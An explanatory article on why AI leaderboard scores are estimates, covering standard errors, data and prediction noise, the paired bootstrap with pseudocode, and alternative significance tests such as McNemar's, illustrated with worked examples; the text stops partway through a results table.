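# Statistical uncertainty in leaderboard rankings: the paired bootstrap over benchmark items, and when close scores cannot be ordered

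## Why a benchmark score is an estimate

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard ranks AI models by their average score on a benchmark. Benchmarks are finite, and some of the best known have only a few hundred items, so part of every gap between two models' scores comes from which items were included. Another part comes from models answering the same item differently on different days. Statistical methods can estimate the size of both parts, and so whether the data support ranking one model above the other. The main method is the paired bootstrap, in which a computer redraws the items thousands of times and recomputes the gap each time.

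Most published comparisons skip this step. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which researchers print the top score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

### From item-level scores to a leaderboard

Suppose three models answer the same ten items, and a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. These item-level scores form a table with one row per item and one column per model.

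| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **70%** | **60%** | **40%** |

A leaderboard usually prints only the bottom row, where A leads B by 10 percentage points. The rows above it show that this lead depends on only a few items. A and B have the same score on seven of the ten items; A alone gets items 3 and 9 right, and B alone gets item 4 right. If the benchmark's makers had happened to leave out items 3 and 9, B would lead 75% to 62.5%, with no change in either model.

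Scores on real benchmarks, which have many more than ten items, swing in the same way but by less. We need to know how large those swings are.

### Items as a sample

Estimating the size of the swing requires some idea of which other items could have been in the benchmark. Miller starts by supposing that the makers drew the items at random from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of possible items. A model's true score is its average over that whole population. The leaderboard average estimates this true score from the items at hand.

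*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the same distinction in machine learning terms. The empirical error is a model's average error on the test data, and the expected error is its average error over the distribution that the test data came from. The empirical error can be read as the expected error only if, among other conditions, there is enough test data and the data are independent of the models, which rules out training on them. If a model has seen the items in training, its score is distorted in a way that resampling cannot reveal.

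Hardly any benchmark strictly meets the assumption of random sampling. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks. They also treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a larger conceptual set, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% took their items entirely from readily accessible datasets. One of their examples of the problem this causes is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would not predict how it does on similar problems with larger numbers.

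It seems best, then, to define the population narrowly, as the items that the same makers would have produced by the same process. The calculations below account for chance in which items were drawn from that population, but not for bias in the population itself.

### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark with 100 true-false items. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, with each model's right answers scattered at random over the items. Is B better?

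The **standard error** is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. In general it is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. For items that are simply right or wrong, with average score *p* on *n* items, this becomes

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a score of 50% is typically about 5 points away from the true score. Halving the standard error to 2.5 points takes 400 items, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items.

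A **confidence interval** uses the standard error to give a range around the score. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, or about 40% to 60% for model A. It is called a 95% interval because, if the makers repeatedly drew a fresh set of 100 items and computed the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score.

The gap between two models has a standard error too. If one treats the two scores as independent, it is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. (Real models tend to find the same items hard, and a paired test, which compares them item by item, exploits this to get a smaller figure.)

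The **null hypothesis** is the assumption that the true gap is zero. If that were so, the gaps measured on new sets of 100 items would scatter around zero, and about two thirds would be within 7 points of it.

The **p-value** is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a gap at least as large as the observed one in either direction. B's 2-point lead is 0.28 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.78, so two equally good models would differ by at least this much in nearly four out of five draws. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which would take a gap of about 14 points here. The p-value is not the probability that the models are equal, and a large one leaves their order unresolved without showing that they are equal.

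**Power** is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a stated size. If B's true score is 60% and A's is 50%, the same unpaired test would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 30% of the time with 100 items, and about 80% of the time with 400. Failing to find a difference on 100 items is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and a power calculation is worth doing before running the benchmark.

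A gap between two scores is hard to interpret without knowing how many items the benchmark has. Miller compares two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, using made-up scores on real benchmarks. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, and trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks. The standard error of the gap, computed without pairing, is about 1 point on MATH and about 4 on HumanEval. So the gap on MATH is good evidence of a difference between the models, but the larger gap on HumanEval is very weak evidence.

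### Data noise and prediction noise

So far all the chance has come from the choice of items. Language models add a second source, because they usually generate text by random sampling and can answer the same item rightly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang separates the two with a standard identity, the law of total variance. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Write A(x, ε) for model A's score on item x when the random seed is ε. Then

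$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A(x,\varepsilon)] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]$$

The first term on the right is the data variance, which measures how much the model's average score on an item, taken over many runs, differs from item to item. The second term is the prediction variance, which measures how much the score on a single item varies between runs, averaged over the items. Dividing each term by the number of items and taking the square root gives a standard error for data noise and another for prediction noise.

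A model that always gets the same half of the items right and the other half wrong has a data variance of 0.25 and a prediction variance of zero. A model with an even chance on every item has a data variance of zero and a prediction variance of 0.25. Both have a true score of 50% and a standard error of 5 points on 100 items. With one answer per item, nobody could tell them apart from their scores. Miller works out a case in between, where a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6, so two thirds of the total variance comes from the model's inconsistency.

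Repeated runs on the same items measure only prediction noise. A model that always or never answers a given item correctly gets the same score every time, so a researcher who used the spread between runs as the error bar would report an error of zero. In Wang's example, model A scores 50 and the other model scores 52. If both answer deterministically, every rerun gives the same scores, but another hundred items from the same source could easily put A ahead. Estimating this data noise requires looking at how scores vary across items.

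Making a model deterministic does not help either. Developers can lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each next word, until it always gives its most likely answer. Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. In his evenly spread example with true-false items, a temperature of zero removes the prediction variance but raises the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, and researchers can no longer reduce any of it by averaging over repeated answers.

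### The objection that a benchmark is a fixed list

Every model on the leaderboard answered the same items, and B scored 52 to A's 50. One could therefore object that hypothetical items are irrelevant to whether B did better than A.

This is right for some purposes. Wang gives the example of a driving knowledge test with a published list of questions, where the goal is to know the answers on that list. Another example is a set of problems that matter in themselves, such as whether P equals NP. Someone who wants those problems solved does not care how a model would do on similar ones. Data noise is irrelevant in such cases.

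Prediction noise remains, though, even when the list of items is identical. If the models' answers vary from run to run, a lead of 52 to 50 on one run may reverse on the next. The claim that one model scores higher than the other holds without qualification only for that run, or for models that always answer the same way.

In *New Report*, its February 2026 announcement of a publication on evaluation statistics, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar items. In an analysis of 22 models, NIST found that the ordinary formula, the standard deviation over the square root of *n*, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes differences between items, which do not matter when the list is fixed. The same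 formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. NIST also notes that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Someone who treats the benchmark as a fixed list should therefore still report an interval, but a narrower one.

Which measure matters depends on what the reader wants to conclude. Few people need solutions to HumanEval's 164 tasks. They look at the score because they want a model that is good at writing other programs. A reader can check this by imagining that the benchmark had used different tasks, equally good and written in the same way. If those tasks would have served the reader just as well, the score is an estimate of an ability, the items are a sample, and the data noise counts. This is true of nearly every claim people base on a leaderboard, including claims such as "this model is better at mathematics".

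### How often papers report uncertainty

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16.0% of them, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo (2026) cites this figure in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, screening by a language model left 522, and 29 expert reviewers settled on the 445.

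That is a little narrower than "any statistics", which would include the averages that every such paper reports. The number is also somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers read each paper in a random sample of 46, and their agreement across all the review's categorical questions was only moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review covers papers that introduce benchmarks, up to 2024. It leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it did not survey live leaderboards, some of which do better. Miller credits one of them, Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, with making confidence intervals popular. Even if the true share were twice as high, most papers would not help a reader judge a close result.

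*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic run setting was missing, most often the temperature or the limit on answer length. Without the temperature, a reader cannot guess how much prediction noise to expect. The paper's tool for flagging scores that disagree between sources applies the same 5% threshold to every benchmark, and the paper lists as a limitation that the tool ignores sampling variance. By the formula above, 5 points is little more than one standard error for a model that scores 50% on HumanEval, but about seven standard errors for a model that scores 50% on MATH.

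If items are scored right or wrong and are independent of one another, a reader can compute a standard error for one model from just its score and the number of items. Comparing two models well also requires the item-level scores, because the precision of the comparison depends on which items each model got right.

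## Testing one pair of models by resampling shared items

Suppose models A and B have each answered the same 500 items. Both solve 350 of them, A alone solves 45, B alone solves 30, and neither solves 75. A scores 395, or 79.0%, and B scores 380, or 76.0%, so A leads by 3.0 percentage points.

This gap comes entirely from the 75 discordant items, those that exactly one of the two models gets right. A got 45 of them right, and the other model got 30. The remaining 425 items add equally to both scores. To judge the gap, we need to know how much the 45 to 30 split would vary if the benchmark's makers had produced another 500 items in the same way. Because we have only the original items, the paired bootstrap draws its new benchmarks from those.

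### The procedure

The paired bootstrap starts with a table of item-level scores and matches the two models' rows by item identifier, not by their position in two files. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for such tests, uses a single table with columns for item, model and score. If one file is sorted differently, matching by position makes the pairs arbitrary, and the interval comes out about as wide as if the models had answered different items. This mistake is easy to miss because both averages are still correct.

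The next step, before looking at the gap, is to decide how to treat refusals, timeouts and unreadable answers. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of whether language models can forecast training runs, compares two forecasters only on the questions that both answered validly. The main alternative is to score a missing answer as wrong. The choice can matter more than the statistics. If B refused 10 of the 45 items that only A solved, scoring those refusals as wrong gives the gap of 3.0 points. Dropping the 10 items leaves 490, of which A solves 385 and B solves 380, so the gap falls to 1.0 point. Scoring refusals as wrong suits a reader who needs an answer every time. Dropping them measures accuracy only on items that both models answer, which favours a model that declines items it would have failed.

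Subtracting B's score from A's on each item gives a paired difference of +1 on 45 items, −1 on 30 and 0 on 425. The average difference is (45 − 30)/500, which is the same gap of 3.0 points.

Each resample consists of 500 items drawn at random from the benchmark's 500, with each item put back before the next draw. Some items come up two or three times, and about 37% do not come up at all. One resample might contain 41 items that only A solves and 36 that only B solves, for a gap of 1.0 point. Another might contain 52 and 27, for a gap of 5.0 points. Each resample must be as large as the benchmark, because the gap would vary more across smaller resamples.

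Both models' scores on an item have to stay together in each resample. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes the usual way to do this, which is to draw one set of item numbers per resample and apply it to every method under comparison. Drawing separate sets for models A and B would lose the pairing.

Repeat the draw about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resampled gaps is a 95% confidence interval, which statisticians call a percentile interval. For items scored 0 or 1, the whole calculation is short:

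```
input: score_A[i], score_B[i] for items i = 1..N

for each item i:
    d[i] = score_A[i] - score_B[i]
total = sum of all d[i]
gap   = 100 * total / N

R = 10000
extreme = 0
for r = 1..R:
    draw N item numbers from 1..N, with replacement
    t = sum of d over the drawn items
    g[r] = 100 * t / N
    if |t - total| >= |total|:
        extreme = extreme + 1

interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of g
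p = (extreme + 1) / (R + 1)
```

In the example, the resampled gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.73 points, which estimates the standard error of the gap. The interval runs from about −0.4 to 6.4 points. It includes zero, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.08, so the pair is unresolved at the usual 5% level. The data lean towards A, but a true gap of zero would produce a lead this large, for one model or the other, about one time in twelve. (A larger benchmark could settle the order if the true gap really is 3 points.)

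Sources differ on how many resamples to take. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, cites advice that 1,000 to 5,000 are enough for a 95% interval, but uses 10,000. O'Connor (2018), in the lecture slides *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*, recommends 10,000 to 100,000. Random variation in the resampling typically moves a p-value near 0.08 by about 0.009 with 1,000 resamples and 0.003 with 10,000. More resamples reduce only this error and do not narrow the interval, because the benchmark still has only 500 items. The number of resamples, R, also limits how small a p-value can get. As Chandrahas notes, the smallest step is 1/(R + 1), so claiming p < 0.0001 requires at least 10,000 resamples.

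### Doing it with a formula

When the score is a plain average, resampling is optional. In his blog post *p-values, CDF's, NLP etc*, O'Connor points out that the test then comes down to dividing the gap by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the paired differences over the square root of the number of items. If *a* is the number of items only A solves and *b* the number only B solves, the standard error is

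$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{a+b}{N} - \left(\frac{a-b}{N}\right)^2\right]}$$

With *a* = 45, *b* = 30 and *N* = 500, this gives a standard error of 1.73 points. The gap is 1.74 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. That seems right for a single pair of accuracy scores on unrelated items, where the bootstrap and the simple formula give nearly the same answer. Resampling is useful because the same few lines of code still work when no simple formula exists. The only change is to recompute each model's score on the drawn items instead of averaging the differences.

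### Why pairing helps

Some items are hard for nearly every model and some are easy for nearly every model. If a draw happens to include many hard items, A's score and B's score fall together, and the gap between them changes much less than either score. The standard identity for the variance of a difference expresses this:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

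Here A and B are the two models' scores on a randomly drawn item. Their covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items.

In the example, Var(A) is 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.1659 and Var(B) is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824. For scores of 0 and 1, the covariance is the share of items that both models solve minus the product of their scores, or 0.70 − 0.79 × 0.76 = 0.0996. An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance term and gets a variance of 0.3483. A paired analysis subtracts twice the covariance and gets 0.3483 − 0.1992 = 0.1491. Dividing each variance by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.64 points unpaired and 1.73 points paired. An unpaired analysis would need about 1,170 items to reach 1.73 points, so pairing reduces the error more than doubling the benchmark would, and it requires no new data if the researcher already has the item-level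 scores.

Pairing reduces data noise but not prediction noise. The covariance between two models' scores comes from item difficulty that they share. A's run-to-run variation on an item is independent of B's, so, as Miller shows, the covariance depends only on each model's average score on each item over many runs.

How much this helps varies between pairs of models and can't be determined from the two scores alone. The table below shows three ways for A to score 79.0% and B to score 76.0% on 500 items. The middle row is the running example.

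| Both solve | Only A | Only B | Neither | Correlation | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 25 | 10 | 95 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.7 to 5.3 | 0.01 |
| 350 | 45 | 30 | 75 | 0.57 | 1.73 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 95 | 80 | 25 | 0.00 | 2.64 | −2.2 to 8.2 | 0.26 |

All three rows would look identical on a leaderboard. In the top row, the models disagree on only 35 items and the lead is significant. In the bottom row, they solve items almost independently, so pairing does not reduce the standard error. If one model tended to succeed where the other failed, the covariance would be negative and the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one. The paired standard error would still be the right one to use, because pairing gives the correct variance for two models tested on the same items. In practice, that variance is usually smaller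 than the unpaired one.

Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, studied systems that researchers had entered in public competitions. Systems from the same research group, whose outputs tend to be alike, reached significance at smaller gaps than systems from different groups. One test set had 690 Chinese sentences, and the task was to find the grammatical links between words. Reading notes on the paper from ÚFAL, a linguistics institute in Prague, give the rule of thumb for this set: a gap of about 1.2 points was usually significant for related systems, and about 1.5 points for unrelated ones. By the same logic, two versions of one model can often be ranked on a smaller gap than two models from different companies.

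Researchers sometimes leave pairing out on purpose. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), a study of small models on a drone benchmark, uses a paired bootstrap over 2,000 shared questions for one comparison. For several others it treats the two runs as independent, and notes that this makes the intervals wider than necessary. Wider intervals are cautious when the aim is to claim that one model is better, but not when it is to claim that a small model is about as good as a large one, because a wider interval is more likely to include zero.

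### Why overlapping error bars are the wrong check

Many readers compare two models by checking whether their error bars overlap. In the example, A's score has a standard error of 1.82 points and a 95% interval from 75.4% to 82.6%. B's has a standard error of 1.91 points and an interval from 72.3% to 79.7%. The intervals overlap heavily in all three rows of the table, including the row where the p-value is 0.01.

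This check fails for two reasons. It ignores the covariance, as any comparison of two separate intervals must. It also adds the half-widths of the two intervals together, even though two independent errors rarely both reach their extremes in opposite directions. The intervals in the example would stop overlapping only at a gap of about 7.3 points. An unpaired test with the same standard errors would need 5.2 points, and the paired test needs 3.4. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, far below 0.05. (That is the figure for independent scores with equal standard errors, and positive covariance makes it smaller still.)

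Arawjo finds that AI companies that draw error bars mostly draw one standard error on each side, often without a label. These bars are about half as wide as 95% intervals. If two of them just touch and the scores are independent, the gap between the scores is 1.41 standard errors of the difference, for a p-value of about 0.16. So a reader who sees a clear space between two unlabelled bars may have very little evidence of a difference, even though two labelled 95% intervals can overlap when the evidence is strong.

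The remedy is to compute a single interval for the gap and check whether it includes zero. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tests paired differences instead of comparing the methods' separate intervals, because every method in the paper answers the same questions. Chandrahas had no item-level scores when he reanalysed a published table of nine models, so he had to use an unpaired test.

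An interval for the gap also gives more information than a label of "significant" or "not significant". Bestgen compared two systems that detect opinions in laptop reviews and found a significant gap of almost 5 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 8 points. A gap of 8 points could matter a great deal to someone choosing a system, but a gap of 1.3 points might not justify using a larger model.

Intervals are just as useful when there is no significant difference. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as assistants in transit kiosks, compares a small specially trained model with GPT-5.4. On 238 cases, the gap is −0.05 points, with an interval from −1.80 to 1.70. On the full set of 955 cases, it is 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.93 to 0.94. Both p-values would be close to 1, but only the larger set makes a true gap of 1.5 points implausible. The paper also compares the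 small model with the same model before its special training. The gain is 1.97 points on the 238 cases and 1.72 on all 955, but only the interval for the full set excludes zero, because four times as many cases make the interval about half as wide.

### Where the method came from

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979, in *Bootstrap Methods*. The paired version became common in language research through machine translation, where the usual score was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. BLEU has no simple standard error because it is computed over a whole test set instead of by averaging sentence scores.

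Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, proposed resampling the sentences instead. He acknowledged that this assumes drawing 300 sentences with replacement from a test set of 300 is as good as drawing 300 new sentences from an infinite supply. To check this assumption, he trained the same translation method to turn each of ten languages into English, which gave him systems of differing quality. He had 30,000 sentences in all 11 languages, which he split into 100 test sets of 300, and he treated a system's score on all 30,000 as its true score. For the Spanish system, the bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true score on 97 of the 100 test sets.

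To compare two systems, Koehn drew 1,000 resamples and counted how often each system scored higher. If one system scored higher in at least 95% of them, he concluded that it was better "with 95% statistical significance". The Spanish system was truly 2.0 BLEU points better than the Danish one, and 65 of the 100 test sets led to that conclusion. The other 35 left the order unresolved. For the Portuguese system, which was only 0.5 points better than the Danish one, 12 test sets led to the right conclusion, one to the wrong conclusion, and 87 to none.

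Across all of Koehn's comparisons, conclusions at the 90% to 94.9% level were right 95% of the time, and he judged the method to be conservative. But that accuracy depends on which systems he compared, and most of his pairs differed widely. For the Portuguese and Danish systems with test sets of 100 sentences, 7% of the test sets led to the right conclusion and 2% to the wrong one, so about two in nine conclusions were wrong. Winning 95% of the resamples does not mean that a system has a 95% chance of being better. When two systems are nearly equal, as the top models on a leaderboard often are, a larger share of the significant results will favor the worse one.

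### Counting wins and recentring on zero

*Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) still uses Koehn's count, reporting as its p-value the share of 10,000 resamples in which the lower-ranked model comes out ahead. This share is not quite a p-value, which has to be calculated as if the true gap were zero. The resampled gaps scatter around 3.0 points instead, because they come from data in which A leads by that much.

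Hall and Wilson (1991), in *Two Guidelines for Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing*, recommend resampling in a way that reflects the null hypothesis, even when the truth is far from it. The simple way to do this for a gap between two models is to subtract the observed gap from every resampled gap. The recentred gaps scatter around zero, and the p-value is the share that are at least as large as the observed gap. The pseudocode above counts gaps in both directions. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues use a one-sided version, counting the resamples in which A leads by more than twice the observed gap. This is equivalent to recentring, since if the observed gap is 3.0 points, a resampled gap of 6.0 becomes 3.0 after the subtraction.

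The two counts nearly agree in the 500-item example. A scores higher in about 95.4% of the resamples, B scores higher in 3.6%, and they tie in 1.0%, so A fails to lead in about 4.6%. A leads by at least 6.0 points in about 4.7%. According to ÚFAL's notes, this agreement requires the resampled gaps to average out to the observed gap and to be spread symmetrically around it. Any score that is an average over items meets the first condition. The second holds approximately when there are many items, by the central limit theorem.

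In practice, the results often differ because one test is one-sided and the other is two-sided. Under Koehn's rule, A is better than B because it wins more than 95% of the resamples, but under the two-sided test the pair is unresolved. Koehn's rule tests only one direction, so its p-value is about half as large. This would be fair if the researcher had decided before seeing any scores to test only whether A beats B. On a leaderboard, the scores usually determine the direction, because the test is whether the model that is ahead is better. At the 5% level, the chance of falsely declaring one of two equally good models better is then about 10%. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* also uses one-sided p-values in the direction of the observed effect. Readers can roughly correct for this by doubling the p-value.

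The formula gives a two-sided figure of 0.08, but the count in the pseudocode gives a figure closer to 0.09 because it includes resamples with a gap of exactly 0 or 6.0 points. The code compares whole-number totals so that rounding does not decide whether those resamples are counted. The conclusion is the same with either figure.

With few items, the two counts can differ badly. For example, if A alone solves three of 10 items, B alone solves none, and the models tie on the other seven, then B cannot win any resample. Counting B's wins therefore gives a p-value of zero, while the recentred one-sided count gives 0.047. Both are much too small, because if each discordant item were equally likely to favour either model, all three would favour A with probability 0.125. McNemar's test and permutation tests, which use the discordant items or the signs of the differences, are safer with so few items.

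Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked how often the bootstrap picks the right system when there are plenty of items (O'Connor's slides reproduce the results). They compared many pairs of parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. They treated the 24,000 sentences of the Brown corpus, a collection of varied American English, as the whole population and drew test sets of 1,600 sentences from it. In 92% of the 942 comparisons with a p-value between 0.04 and 0.06, the bootstrap picked the parser that was better on the full corpus.

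They then took pairs of parsers that differed at about the same significance level on one section of a *Wall Street Journal* corpus and checked whether each pair kept its order on other text. The order held for 83% of the pairs on one other section of that corpus, 71% on another, and 48% on the Brown corpus, which is no better than chance. The bootstrap had estimated only how the gap would vary over more sentences from the section it resampled, not over other kinds of text.

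## Choosing a test, and what goes wrong with few items

The paired bootstrap has several alternatives, and at least one is simpler when items are scored right or wrong. On a benchmark with 500 items or more, the choice of test rarely changes the conclusion. With a few dozen items it can, and the ordinary bootstrap is one of the weaker options.

### McNemar's test for right-or-wrong items

The psychologist Quinn McNemar's 1947 test uses only the discordant items. If two models have the same true score, each discordant item is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. In the 500-item example, A alone solves 45 items and B alone solves 30. The p-value is the chance that 75 fair tosses split at least this unevenly.

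The asymptotic form of the test gets this chance from a normal approximation. With *a* items that only A solves and *b* that only B solves, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b} = \frac{15^2}{75} = 3.0$$

If the true gap is zero, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. A value of 3.0 gives a p-value of 0.083, so the pair is unresolved. The paired formula in the previous section gave nearly the same answer because it differs only by a small correction to the standard error for the observed gap. McNemar's test omits that correction because it assumes the true gap is zero.

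The exact form adds up the coin-toss probabilities. The chance of 45 or more heads in 75 tosses is 0.053, and doubling it to cover both directions gives 0.105. This needs no approximation, but it is conservative. Splits come in whole items, so the test's false-positive rate is usually below 5% rather than exactly 5%. With five discordant items, the test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, because even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.0625.

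The mid-p form is less conservative because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.085 in the 500-item example and 0.031 for a 5–0 split. This increases power, but the false positive rate is no longer guaranteed to stay at or below 5%.

### Tests that also handle partial credit

Many benchmarks give partial credit, such as a mark out of 10. McNemar's test doesn't apply to these, but the formula from the previous section does, and statisticians call it the paired z test. The paired t test is the same calculation with a stricter threshold for small samples (2.09 standard errors for 20 items, against 1.96 for very many). Both tests need the average difference to be roughly normally distributed, and both need the general standard error, which is based on how much the scores actually vary. Miller points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models also used the formula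 for right-or-wrong items on fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

A permutation test swaps the two models' scores on each item with probability one half, recomputes the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one. The test assumes that the two scores on an item are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. For right-or-wrong items, a swap changes the gap only if one model is right and the other is wrong, so the permutation test is equivalent to the exact McNemar test. One drawback is that it doesn't directly give an interval for the gap.

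The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the non-zero paired differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the total rank of those favouring A with the total for B. It assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. Because it uses ranks instead of sizes, a few extreme items cannot dominate the result. This can be a defect for leaderboards, which rank by averages. If, on 60 items marked out of 10, A scores one mark more than B on 48 items and five marks fewer on the other 12, B's average is higher by 2 percentage points. Yet the Wilcoxon test finds a significant difference in A's favour (p = 0.04), while a paired t test finds no significant difference (p = 0.52). The t test suits leaderboards better because it tests the difference in averages.

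| Test | Scores it suits | What it needs | p in the 500-item example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired z or t | Any score averaged over items | A roughly normal average difference | 0.08 |
| McNemar, asymptotic | Right or wrong | Plenty of discordant items | 0.083 |
| McNemar, mid-p | Right or wrong | Tolerance for slightly over 5% false positives | 0.085 |
| McNemar, exact | Right or wrong | Nothing further | 0.105 |
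| Permutation | Any, including whole-test scores | Interchangeable scores under the null | 0.105 |
| Wilcoxon | Partial credit | Symmetric differences under the null | 0.083 |
| Paired bootstrap | Any, including whole-test scores | Enough items to stand in for the population | 0.09 |

All of these tests assume that the items are independent of one another, and all of them leave this pair unresolved.

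### When resampling is worth the trouble

Miller argues against bootstrapping a plain average because, by the central limit theorem, the average over many items is close to normal, so the standard error is enough. This argument does not extend to scores that aren't averages over items, such as BLEU, the translation score from the previous section, and F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that it finds). How much one item adds to F1 depends on the other items, so there are no item-level scores to subtract. Statisticians can use calculus to derive an approximate standard error for F1, but each new metric needs its own derivation, which the bootstrap avoids.

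Resampling doesn't make up for a lack of data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated F1 scores on test sets of 3 to 100 items and found that the bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

Whether the bootstrap is useful for a weighted composite depends on how the composite combines its scores. Suppose an index gives equal weight to two benchmarks, one with 100 items and a standard error of 4 points for the gap between two models, the other with 5,000 items and a standard error of 0.6. The standard error of the index's gap is ½√(4² + 0.6²), or about 2.0 points, so no resampling is necessary. Nearly all of that error comes from the smaller benchmark, which a reader who saw only the total of 5,100 items could miss. But if the index takes a geometric mean, or rescales each score relative to the best model, a formula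 becomes awkward and the bootstrap is easier. The resampling should then draw items separately within each benchmark and keep the number of items in each benchmark the same.

Machine translation researchers, who had to work with BLEU, compared the two resampling methods early on. Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, found that the permutation test, which they called approximate randomization, gave more conservative p-values than the bootstrap, and they recommended it for that reason. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, checked the tests against a large set of human judgements of which system was better. They found the paired bootstrap, the unpaired bootstrap and approximate randomization about equally accurate. For translation from English to Spanish, no combination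 of test and metric was demonstrably better than chance. The problem there was probably the metrics, which a better significance test could not have fixed.

### How the tests compare at 500 items

Simulation can check a test because the true gap is known. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five tests on simulated pairs of models answering 500 right-or-wrong items. It used 1,500 simulated benchmarks for each setting, with true scores from 50% to 90% and varying correlation between the models.

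When the true gap was zero, every test's false-positive rate was within 1.1 points of 5%, which is about as close as 1,500 trials can establish. Kotawala then set the true gap to give a theoretical power of 80%. The asymptotic and mid-p forms of McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap reached a median power of 79%. The exact form and the continuity-corrected asymptotic form, which approximates the exact one, reached 76%. In their worst settings, these two conservative tests missed the 80% target by about 10 points, and the other three by 5 or 6.

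At this size, the choice among the five tests matters little, though the two conservative ones are slightly worse. Kotawala recommends the formula for right-or-wrong items and the bootstrap for items with partial credit. Choosing the bootstrap for partial credit seems to be mostly a matter of convenience, since a paired t test can handle it too.

### Fewer than 100 items

Arawjo ran a much broader set of small-sample simulations, with right-or-wrong scores, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and marks from 1 to 5. Some used synthetic data, including deliberately difficult cases such as models that almost never disagree. The others used small subsets of real benchmark results. The table gives the false-positive rates on synthetic data for tests that should have a rate of 5%.

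| Test | Right or wrong: 20 items | 50 | 100 | Continuous: 20 items | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
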